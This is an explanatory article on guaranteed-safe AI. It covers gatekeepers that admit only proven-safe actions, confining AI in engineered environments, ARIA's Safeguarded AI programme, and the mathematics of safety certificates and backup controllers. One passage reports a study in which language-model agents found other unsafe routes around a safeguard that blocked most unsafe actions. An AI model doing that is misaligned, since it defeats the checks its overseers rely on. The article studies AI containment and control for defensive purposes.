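# Guaranteed-safe AI in engineered closed environments

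## What is a safety guarantee for AI, and why would closing the environment help?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a mathematical safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will never cause a specified harm or a proved upper limit on the probability that it will. Engineers have proved safety properties of railway systems and of an aircraft collision avoidance system (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Developers of general-purpose AI mostly rely on testing, which can expose faults but cannot show that none remain. Some researchers hope to get guarantees for capable AI by using it only inside bounded domains, which are limited areas of operation with listed sensors, actuators (devices such as valves and motors through which a controller acts), states and connections to the outside. Electricity grids, automated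 laboratories and factories are the usual candidates. The main objection is that much of what people want from AI lies outside such domains.

Two examples show why a system's surroundings matter: a chatbot that answers questions from the public, and a controller that sets the heater on a vessel of liquid in a laboratory.

A developer can prove modest facts about a chatbot's text, such as that no reply exceeds 500 words, but the guarantee people want is that the chatbot will not give harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains why this is hard to state and even harder to prove. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and on many facts about that person's life, so the proof would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable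 way to identify a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

For the vessel, the harm is a number on a thermometer. Say the liquid must stay below 95 °C. Its temperature *T* follows a simple heat balance:

*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *u* + *q* − *k*(*T* − *R*)

Here *C* is the vessel's heat capacity, *u* the heater's power, *q* the heat from any chemical reaction in the liquid, *R* the room temperature, and *k* the heat the vessel loses per degree above room temperature. In an invented example, the heater delivers at most 1,000 watts, reactions release at most 200 watts, the room never gets above 30 °C, and the vessel loses at least 20 watts per degree. At 90 °C it loses at least 20 × (90 − 30) = 1,200 watts, which is the most it can gain. A vessel that starts below 90 °C therefore never gets hotter than that. This holds for every controller, including a brilliant or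 malicious one, because the argument doesn't depend on the controller's program.

### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one whose quantitative safety guarantee comes from three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions and other events change its surroundings. For the vessel, it is the heat balance and the four limits. The *safety specification* states precisely which states or courses of events are acceptable, sometimes with a maximum probability of violation; here it is the 95 °C limit. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Society's judgement of acceptable risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation,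 should determine the specification under this definition.

In the formal version, a policy π gives the probabilities of the AI's next action for each history of observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number is in a permissible range. This definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it also allows estimates that only converge on the right answer as computing time grows. The vessel has the stricter kind of guarantee, which does not rely on such estimates.

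Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a classifier's answer, but such a proof does not establish physical safety, as Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan for the British research agency ARIA. One sample specification in the plan requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller's output contains no people or injuries, so checking this specification requires a model of the controller's surroundings.

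The same plan describes a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that allows an AI's action or controller only if it comes with a proof that passes the check. The AI does the hard work of finding the proof, and a much simpler program checks it, so nobody has to trust or even understand the AI.

A gatekeeper that admits no unsafe programs must reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this for any finite set of rules backed by checkable evidence. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is unproven. This limit matters less for engineering than it may seem, because a gatekeeper can reject such a program and wait for a plainer one that does the same job. Pérez-Acle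 shows that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and none that it must refuse.

### A proof covers the model

If a technician wraps the vessel in an insulating blanket and its heat loss falls to 5 watts per degree, the calculated ceiling rises from 90 °C to 270 °C. The proof contains no mistake, but the list of possible events it started from did not include the blanket.

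Formal methods help expose assumptions. Platzer gives the example of proving that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it was released. The proof must assume that the ball starts at rest, because somebody may have thrown it upwards. Formal methods can expose this assumption because starting speed is already a variable in the model. But logic applied to the model cannot reveal that it leaves out something else, such as a gust of wind.

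The same limit applies to software. In April 2026 a programmer tested a data-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, and described the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Across 105 million test runs, the verified code produced no memory faults. The tests found two bugs outside that code, one in a part of the program that nobody had verified and the other in the underlying software that every Lean proof relies on.

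The checker can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Now that AI can find such enormous proofs, the weak points lie outside the search for proofs. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the successor to Dalrymple's plan of the same name, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with care. AI can also help write the assumptions. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) presents a system that explores small puzzle environments, works out their rules and proves theorems about them in Lean. The theorems hold if the rules are right, and the only way to test the rules is to interact further with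 the environment.

Even a small chance of error in the model accumulates over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each second, a proof about one day's operation supports only about 92 per cent confidence.

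### Probabilities, possibilities and overapproximation

World models have to represent two kinds of ignorance. If service records show that a heater's switch sticks once in 10,000 uses, the modeller can write down a probability. If there are no such records for when a technician will open the vessel's lid, the modeller can list the possibilities (now, later, never) without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds in each of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and the literature on guaranteed safe AI often uses the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Platzer considers nondeterminism essential when other agents are present, since it is hard to know exactly what the car in front, for example, will do, or when.

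A model can combine the two. For example, it might give the chance of a stuck switch as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, without specifying where in that range it lies. The verifier then uses the worst value in the range.

A *sound overapproximation* is a model that may allow events that never happen but omits none that can. The vessel's model allows the room to reach 30 °C. If the laboratory never gets above 24 °C, the model is inaccurate, but anything proved for the wider range also holds in the narrower one. Performance suffers, however, because the heater has to be weaker than the real room would require. Supporters are therefore not much troubled by the complaint that all models are wrong, since they only need a model whose errors are on the side of caution. Engineers still have to defend the empirical claim that a given model meets this condition, using physics, measurement and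 inspection.

### What goes wrong in the open

If the vessel's controller also orders its own chemicals, negotiates with suppliers and advises customers, it is engaged in open-world action, which means acting among people, markets, networks or places where the possible events cannot be listed in advance. If the modeller includes only the events that come to mind, the model is incomplete and the proof may fail without warning. The modeller can keep the model sound by allowing for almost anything, but if the reaction heat *q* has no upper limit, neither does the temperature, and no controller passes, not even one that leaves the heater off.

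Roboticists call this second outcome the freezing robot problem. A robot planning a path through a crowd allows for every movement each pedestrian might make. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes how these cautious predictions can together block every way forward. The crowd need not be very dense. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites experiments in which performance became three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot stopped altogether at 0.55.

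Predicting each pedestrian's movements better does not solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another and the robot has to rely on this. Sun and colleagues therefore model how willing the other person is to give way, and their robot gets through a simulated doorway smoothly. This is sensible for navigation, but a model that relies on people stepping aside excludes the person who does not, so it is no longer a sound basis for a proof.

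*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, also found no software agent built on a language model that has a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. The main obstacle was specifications. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations kept the intended meaning. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Each of these figures rests on very little evidence, and Dantas and colleagues expect later studies to change many of the field's numbers substantially.

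Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. The first reply seems right, but the second is not enough, since a model good enough for planning may still be neither sound nor open to human audit. They concede that engineers may be unable to build accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or delicate ecosystems, but note that handmade models have worked where the operating environment is known or controllable.

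### Engineering the surroundings

Engineers can sometimes change an environment to fit a model that would otherwise not match it. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls this "enveloping", after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach, and observes that people have been doing it for decades without fully realizing it. A dishwasher, for example, is a robot sold with its envelope, a closed box. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, compares it with a humanoid robot told to wash the dishes, which might make mistakes that cannot arise inside the box, such as scouring a nonstick pan or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate.

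Floridi had in mind weak machines that needed simple surroundings to work at all. Guaranteed-safe AI may be extremely capable, but its surroundings still have to be simple because our ability to prove things about complex ones is limited. A *closed environment* here means a bounded domain engineered so that, as far as possible, only things the world model covers can happen in it.

| Change to the surroundings | Effect on the world model | In the case of the vessel |
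|---|---|---|
| Remove objects and people | Whole classes of event drop out, including human behaviour, the hardest to bound | Nobody can add a blanket or open the lid during heating |
| Limit actuator force | Every action has a smaller range of consequences, whatever the AI chooses | The heating element cannot exceed 1,000 watts |
| Standardise materials | Physical quantities vary within narrower ranges | Only approved liquids enter, so reactions stay under 200 watts |
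| Add sensors | The current state is less uncertain, and departures from the model become visible | Two thermometers and a switch on the lid |
| Restrict connections | Fewer influences arrive from outside the model | No network link lets an outsider change the settings |

Sensors help detect problems but, unlike the other measures, don't prevent them. They supply live observations to a runtime monitor, a program that compares those observations with the world model and raises an alarm when the two don't match. The alarm is useful only if there is time to act on it and something safe to switch to, such as a simple backup controller.

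Every row of the table also adds an assumption, such as that the door stays locked or that the label on the drum is correct. This is still a good trade, because an inspector can try a door or measure a heating element, whereas nobody can verify that no member of the public will ever misuse a piece of advice.

The trade-off gets worse as the domain grows. Robbins explains that full envelopment for driverless cars would mean keeping pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off the roads, making signs and lane markings transmit signals, and never letting the cars leave the prepared zone. People might reasonably decide that such an envelope is not worth having. Floridi had a related worry that people would end up adjusting their lives to suit their machines.

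### Limits on place, power and information

People use "confining" an AI to mean three different kinds of limit. The first is on *where* it acts, as with a robot arm bolted to the floor of a locked room, or computer hardware that provably works only in a given area. The second is on *what it can do* there, such as how much heat it can apply or which molecules it can make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The third is on *what information it exchanges* with the outside. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that works only with a theorem prover and can do nothing except add to a library of formal facts.

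All three have counterparts in software. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal verification can ensure that an agent operates only within approved systems, that access controls govern what a process may read or write, and that limits on data leaving the system are enforced.

A system can be tightly limited in one respect and almost unlimited in another. An AI chemist in a sealed room is strictly limited in where it can act, but if it can synthesise any compound, its power has almost no limit. If it emails its recipes to customers, the room does not contain what they make from them. A grid controller with no internet connection may still be able to black out a city. The chatbot affects the world only by exchanging information with people, and nobody can model people. Counting actuators would miss this and rank the chatbot as the safest of these systems, because it has no valves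 or motors.

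## Who has proposed or tried this, and how have the plans changed?

The main proposals come from a small, overlapping group. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the largest attempt to put the idea into practice. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's 16 co-authors, helped run the programme from before its launch and had become its director by May 2026. The other co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

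### Where the method is meant to apply

Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that she thinks the method works best in domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences don't lead to very different outcomes. Her examples include managing electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. She does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. For example, a grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households fairly well without being able to predict when any one of them will boil a kettle.

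Ammann also limits the method to a range of AI capability. The range starts with systems that could help malicious people do large-scale harm, for which she expects current safety methods to be inadequate. It ends at systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because a world model cannot include physics that nobody knows. She describes the method, within this range, as high-security containment that still lets people get useful information out of the AI. It does not involve changing the AI's goals.

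One critic Ammann answers is Andrew Dickson, whose *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, strong guarantees that drones will never hurt people, or chatbots proved never to misinform, and that guarantees against an AI escaping human control are even less likely. Ammann concedes the point about chatbots but defends the goal of provably safe DNA synthesisers. In her account, Dickson holds that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the entire human body, molecule by molecule. She replies that a safety check could instead compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If no pair would, the virus cannot infect a person. The check is a sound overapproximation, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.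 Ammann admits that her wider plan for using such checks against biological threats is too hard for current technology, so her reply describes a model that would be sufficient but does not yet show that anyone can build it.

She answers the complaint that such applications are too narrow to matter by arguing that the same workflow could produce many of them in different fields. That depends on how easily people can build and check a new world model for each field.

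### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, makes a related proposal that does not require proofs. It defines bounded AI as a system that can have large effects, but only in a chosen domain and subject to constraints within it. Judging a system means asking how large its effects could be inside and outside the domain, and whether people could interrupt them in time in each case. The bounds should be tighter outside the domain, where people have less control. The post describes guaranteed safe AI as one of several special cases or close relatives of bounded AI.

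The older idea of "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky put forward in 2012, limits a system to answering questions and recommending actions that people then carry out. A standard objection is that an AI that acts for itself is often much more useful, so its owners will be tempted to let it act. Bounded AI is allowed to act, but only within its domain.

Unlike Dalrymple and Ammann, Mateusz wants to limit what the AI is able to do as well as what it can reach. One example is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or organoids (small lab-grown tissues). It needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party would check every experiment before it ran.

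This assumes that developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Mateusz points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which is powerful in biology but little use for anything else. The other evidence is weaker, and is largely odd failures in the general models of the time, such as one that could answer doctoral-level questions but not play noughts and crosses well. Mateusz concedes that such gaps may not last. A proof that holds for every controller, like the one for the heated vessel, doesn't require abilities to be separable. Mateusz also excludes domains that are both very dangerous and poorly understood, such as research on AI safety itself.

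### The 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple published the first version of his programme thesis, ARIA's term for a programme plan, in February 2024. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work while operating only behind a gatekeeper. He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address a particular doubt.

| Technical area | The doubt | The planned demonstration |
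|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can specify formally what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians model their own systems and write specifications, with a proof checker for AI to use |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | A trained controller, tested in simulation, that has verified safety bounds and outperforms uncertified controllers |
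| Applications | The economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps such a system in production use |

By the end, Dalrymple hoped to have a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. The AI would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His suggested domains included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio channels in mobile networks. Scientists should already understand the domain and be able to measure it in enough detail, and there should be an existing method to compare with. The remaining difficulty should be mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also used a game-theory model to argue that success would make it rational for rival developers to accept the restriction.

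ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, seven of them now closed. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the 2024 funding call for applications of the theory, gives a first-phase budget of £5.4 million for around ten teams to establish what users needed, find data and set benchmarks. A second phase worth £8.4 million was due to start about a year later. The application projects include SAGEflex, on electricity grids, and SAILS, on medicine supply chains. The largest single award was to be £18 million for machine learning, offered to one organisation that would host the whole research agenda. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

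### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, so he told colleagues that he would probably not select any applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop the competition, and ARIA then stopped it.

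The cancelled work included the programme's own test of whether a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones. Faster progress in general models does not answer that question, and the cancellation did not show that certified controllers are impossible or uncompetitive. A model that is better at finding proofs makes certification easier, but it may also make uncertified controllers more attractive.

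In an undated notice from 2026, ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or processes. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few. The applications were meant to demonstrate a way of supplying AI through gatekeepers that would be much less risky than offering it as a general-purpose chatbot. This relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA cancelled the phase because it concluded that events had proved this wrong. A safe way to use a powerful model does much less to reduce overall risk if anyone can use an equally powerful one without the safeguards.

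In a second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI was progressing quickly, which had led ARIA to move the £18 million into tooling, the new name for scaffolding. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It now has two areas, tooling and applications, and is due to end in late 2027.

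The tooling is meant to let a small human team direct large numbers of AI agents as they write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can describe software, physical processes and neural networks together, and a database that can reject any new entry without a valid proof. If this works, each new world model would take less work to build, as her earlier argument about many narrow applications requires. She lists as an open question how much help AI can give when people cannot simply trust it. The answer depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI models are, so the programme does not entirely avoid the alignment problem.

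Cybersecurity is the first application, and a funding call for verified security software accompanied the change. A good precedent is HACMS, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned formally verified software that held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But the proofs took a great deal of labour, and the amount needed grew steeply as systems got larger. Ammann expects AI to reduce this labour, and considers the work urgent because AI is also getting better at attacking computers. Dalrymple also favoured cybersecurity because feedback comes much faster in information technology. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

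Physical control remains a later goal. Ammann names energy, transport and industrial processes among the fields to enter as the tools mature. She also describes systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller under one certificate. As of May, she had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

The plans of 2024 and 2026 use much of the same mathematics for different purposes. Dalrymple's plan was to restrict powerful AI and have it do useful work in bounded domains. Ammann's plan is mainly to use AI to build trustworthy software and equipment in a world where unrestricted AI is already in use. Its success would show that AI can help produce verified systems, but not that society can do without AI that acts in the open world.

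### What the application teams have delivered

The best-documented application project is SAILS, led by the software company HASH. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH's report on its 2025 work, describes more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH also built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to turn them into mathematical models, and generated artificial data for prototypes. It identified six possible uses, from responding to shortages to planning factories five to ten years ahead.

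One of the six is about medicines that must stay cold, typically between 2 and 8 °C. The AI would predict when a shipment was about to get too warm and choose a response, such as rerouting it or holding it in cold storage. The world model covers the weather and other conditions along each route, how the medicine degrades, and what replacement stock is available. The safety specification forbids delivering any batch that has failed or is still awaiting assessment after getting too warm, and it forbids any response that increases the risk of overheating.

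Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's founder, explains the modelling in an undated post for the research lab Ink & Switch. The team uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when events occur. A token might be a batch of vaccine, the places a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine, and an event the unloading of the lorry. In HASH's version, each token also carries quantities, such as temperature and remaining shelf life, that change continuously and partly at random. Software can simulate a proposed policy many times to see how it performs. Separate verification techniques check whether the system could reach forbidden states, including through combinations of failures that have never happened. The programme has produced Petrinaut, an open-source library for such models, which HASH now uses in its commercial platform.

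The interviews were less encouraging about the domain itself. The most consistent obstacle was getting usable data. Many important decisions relied on knowledge that experts had never written down, and outside suppliers were often unable or unwilling to share information. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published on 25 June, Vilkinsons said that a supply chain people describe as ten steps may really have 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for handling problems. Ammann and Dalrymple both name supply chains as suitable, but these findings raise doubts about whether they meet Dalrymple's requirement that a domain be well understood and easy enough to measure. A supply chain also extends across many companies and countries, so nobody can engineer its surroundings as they could a locked laboratory. For plans that extend years ahead, HASH itself promises only estimates of probability,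 because uncertainty grows with time.

Many of the people HASH interviewed did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to approve or change the AI's decisions. HASH therefore proposes to start by combining a company's data and documenting its decisions, then add monitoring, prediction and recommendations, and automate suitable decisions only at the end.

HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026. In the June interview, its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said pilots were already under way, and Vilkinsons said the goal for the next year was to move into real-world applications. HASH has not reported a production deployment of a controller with a safety certificate. In early December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed none by any other team, and the programme was inviting applications only for cybersecurity.

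## How is an AI controller proved safe inside a bounded domain?

The mathematics for certifying a controller already exists, and a single heated vessel can illustrate it. Engineers describe how the vessel behaves, set limits on what can disturb it, and specify which states are unsafe. They then find a certificate, check it, and run the AI with a backup controller ready to take over.

### One vessel, step by step

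The vessel in the first section was safe under any controller because its heater was too weak to overheat it. Most useful equipment is strong enough to do damage, so a proof has to restrict the commands. Take a more powerful vessel whose contents must not exceed 80 °C and whose controller issues one command a minute. If the temperature is *x* at the start of a minute, then at the end of it the temperature is

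*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *w*

The command *u* can be anything from −5 (full cooling) to 5 (full heating). The disturbance *w* covers everything else that heats or cools the liquid, such as a reaction or a draught, and engineers have established that it stays between −2 and 2. An AI chooses *u*, perhaps to finish each batch as quickly as possible.

The AI has to choose *u* before anyone knows *w*, so the proof assumes the worst, which is *w* = 2. The temperature then stays within the limit only if *x* + *u* + 2 ≤ 80, which means

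*u* ≤ 78 − *x*

The rule works only if it always permits at least one command, and it does. When *x* is at most 80, the right-hand side is at least −2, so full cooling at −5 always satisfies the rule and can serve as the backup command. If the vessel starts at or below 80 and the controller follows the rule, the vessel is therefore still at or below 80 a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. Mathematicians call a set of states invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it.

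| Temperature now | Highest command allowed | Worst temperature after that command | Worst temperature after the backup command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 77 | 67 |
| 75 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| 78 | 0 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | −2 | 80 | 77 |

A gatekeeper for this vessel needs a thermometer and a line or two of code. It passes on the AI's command if the command obeys the rule, and otherwise sends −5. Up to 73 °C, the rule allows any command. As with the first vessel, the proof doesn't refer to the AI's program, so it holds for an AI of any size.

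Safety also depends on the equipment. If the strongest cooling were −1, repeated disturbances of 2 would raise the temperature by a degree a minute from any starting point, and no controller could prevent it. The designers would have to install a stronger cooler or keep out whatever causes the disturbances.

Suppose that a contaminated ingredient makes the reaction hotter, and *w* reaches 6. At 78 °C the rule allows a command of 0, and the liquid reaches 84 °C. The backup fails too, because full cooling from 80 °C leads to 80 − 5 + 6 = 81 °C, and the temperature keeps climbing by a degree a minute. As with the insulating blanket, the proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances between −2 and 2.

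A runtime monitor can calculate each disturbance afterwards, as *x*′ − *x* − *u*, and raise an alarm if it is out of range. If the monitor catches the first disturbance of 6 as the liquid reaches 66 °C, full cooling leaves 14 minutes to drain the vessel before the liquid reaches the temperature limit. If the liquid was already at 78 °C when the disturbance began, the alarm comes after the damage. The safety of the real vessel therefore depends on whether the assumed disturbance bound of 2 is correct.

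### Barrier certificates

This vessel can be kept safe from any state that is safe now. Other equipment has inertia, so it can be within its limits even when no command can keep it there. The same would be true of the vessel if each command took a minute to have any effect. If the liquid were at 79 °C and a command of 0 had already been sent, a disturbance of 2 would take it to 81 °C, above the limit, whatever the controller did next.

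A barrier certificate is a function that marks off a set of states from which the system will stay safe. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give three conditions for the region where the function is zero or more: it must contain every starting state, it must contain no unsafe state, and the system must never leave it once inside. For the original vessel, the function 80 − *x* meets all three. The vessel with the delay needs a smaller region, where the temperature is at most 80 and the temperature plus the pending command is at most 78.

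Real equipment changes continuously, and the third condition then becomes a limit on speed. If *B* is the certificate, some available command must ensure that

d*B*/d*t* ≥ −α(*B*)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when *B* does. The system may approach the boundary of the region, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and cannot cross. Engineers call a *B* with this property a control barrier function. They have used such functions for robot arms, cruise control, two-legged robots and satellites, according to Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

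A control barrier function shows that a safe command always exists, but it doesn't ensure that the controller issues one. The vessel's gatekeeper ensures this by filtering the controller's commands. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), an overview of work at Oxford, describes the alternative of producing a controller and a certificate together and verifying the pair. This removes the need for a filter, but the proof must then cover the controller's own calculations, so the size of the AI matters again.

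### Bounding a probability

For some disturbances, engineers know the frequency but have no firm upper limit. Suppose the vessel is cooling at −5 after a batch, and each minute has an independent 1 in 10 chance of a surge with *w* = 10. Otherwise *w* is 0. Enough surges in a row would break any limit, so a worst-case proof is impossible. Engineers can still bound the chance of a breach.

One way to bound the chance that an AI controller ever reaches an unsafe state is to find a function *V* of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. That chance is then at most the value of *V* at the start.

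A gambling example shows why. Someone who starts with 5p, cannot go into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £1. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £1 would end up with more than 5p on average, which is impossible in games that are fair or worse. Mathematicians call a function like *V* a supermartingale.

For the cooling vessel, *V* = 9<sup>(*x* − 80)/5</sup> works. A surge raises the temperature by a net 5 °C and multiplies *V* by 9, while an ordinary minute lowers the temperature by 5 °C and divides *V* by 9. On average *V* stays the same, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1. At 70 °C, *V* is 1/81, so the chance of ever exceeding 80 °C from there is at most 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. The exact chance is 1 in 729, so the certificate overestimates the risk.

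A vessel in regular use is harder to certify because every new batch brings the risk back, and over unlimited time even a tiny recurring risk becomes nearly certain to cause a breach. The method can still give a bound that grows with time. If *V* rises by at most *c* per step on average, the chance of a breach within *n* steps is at most the starting value plus *c* × *n*. With one-minute steps, a starting value of 0.01 and a *c* of one in a million, the bound after 10,000 steps, about a week, is 2 per cent.

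Designers usually want the system to complete a task as well as avoid harm. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a function that starts at 1 or less, is at least λ on unsafe states, and falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target. Since the function cannot fall below zero, the system cannot run for ever without reaching the target. If λ is 100, the probability that the system reaches the target without passing through an unsafe state is at least 99 per cent.

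In the same work, Žikelić and colleagues train neural networks for separate parts of a task, each with its own certificate, and join them into one controller. They demonstrate this on a simulated journey through nine rooms with random disturbances. Small losses add up across stages, so ten stages guaranteed at 99 per cent each give only about 90 per cent overall. They therefore also prove a tighter bound for each stage.

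### Letting an AI find the certificate

Engineers can find a certificate as simple as 80 − *x* without a computer. For complicated equipment, they have traditionally built certificates by hand from physical ideas such as stored energy, or used an optimisation program to find a suitable polynomial. Polynomials are limiting: researchers have reported that for one common test system with only two variables, the usual optimisation method finds no certificate of degree less than six.

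A neural network can represent many more shapes. Abate describes a loop in which a network first trains on sampled states until it appears to satisfy the certificate's conditions. A solver that has the full equations of the model then searches for any state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, that state goes into the training data and the loop repeats. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a certificate. The guarantee comes entirely from the solver, which covers the infinitely many states between the samples.

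Certificates also exist for software and chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) trained neural networks as certificates on random runs of standard hardware designs, then used a solver to check them. The method outperformed the leading academic and commercial tools for verifying such designs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are forms of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every case given unlimited time, and at level 8 it can also measure how much remains uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that failure is impossible. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. The vessel's rule belongs at level 10. A learned certificate that passes an exact check reaches level 9 but not level 10, because people can't read a neural network as a proof.

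They also observe that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check ordinary formal proofs. Checking a neural certificate takes more elaborate methods, which can be wrong. Ren and colleagues point out that some earlier methods treated a common type of network as if it had a well-defined slope everywhere, although it has sharp corners. That shortcut is not rigorous enough to prove that nothing crosses a boundary.

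A search can also fail because the system is unsafe, the network was too small, or the solver ran out of time, and it is hard to tell which. A gatekeeper has to reject the controller in all of these cases.

### Checking only that the backup can recover

A designer can check the AI's decisions one at a time instead of certifying the AI itself or finding a certificate that covers every state. The simplex architecture, a long-established control design, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple backup controller. A decision module switches to the backup whenever the advanced controller might soon cause a safety violation. In the original version, engineers had to prove in advance that the backup was safe, and there is no straightforward way to do this when the system's equations are nonlinear.

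Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. In their version neither controller needs a proof, because the decision module always holds a complete escape plan that it has already checked. Each step runs as follows:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and ends in something the system can safely do for ever.
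3. The decision module uses the model to check the plan against every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
5. The system carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a good plan, and the decision module only replaces it with another good one, so the system always has a good plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense, provided the model is right and the decision module works correctly. The AI regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes again.

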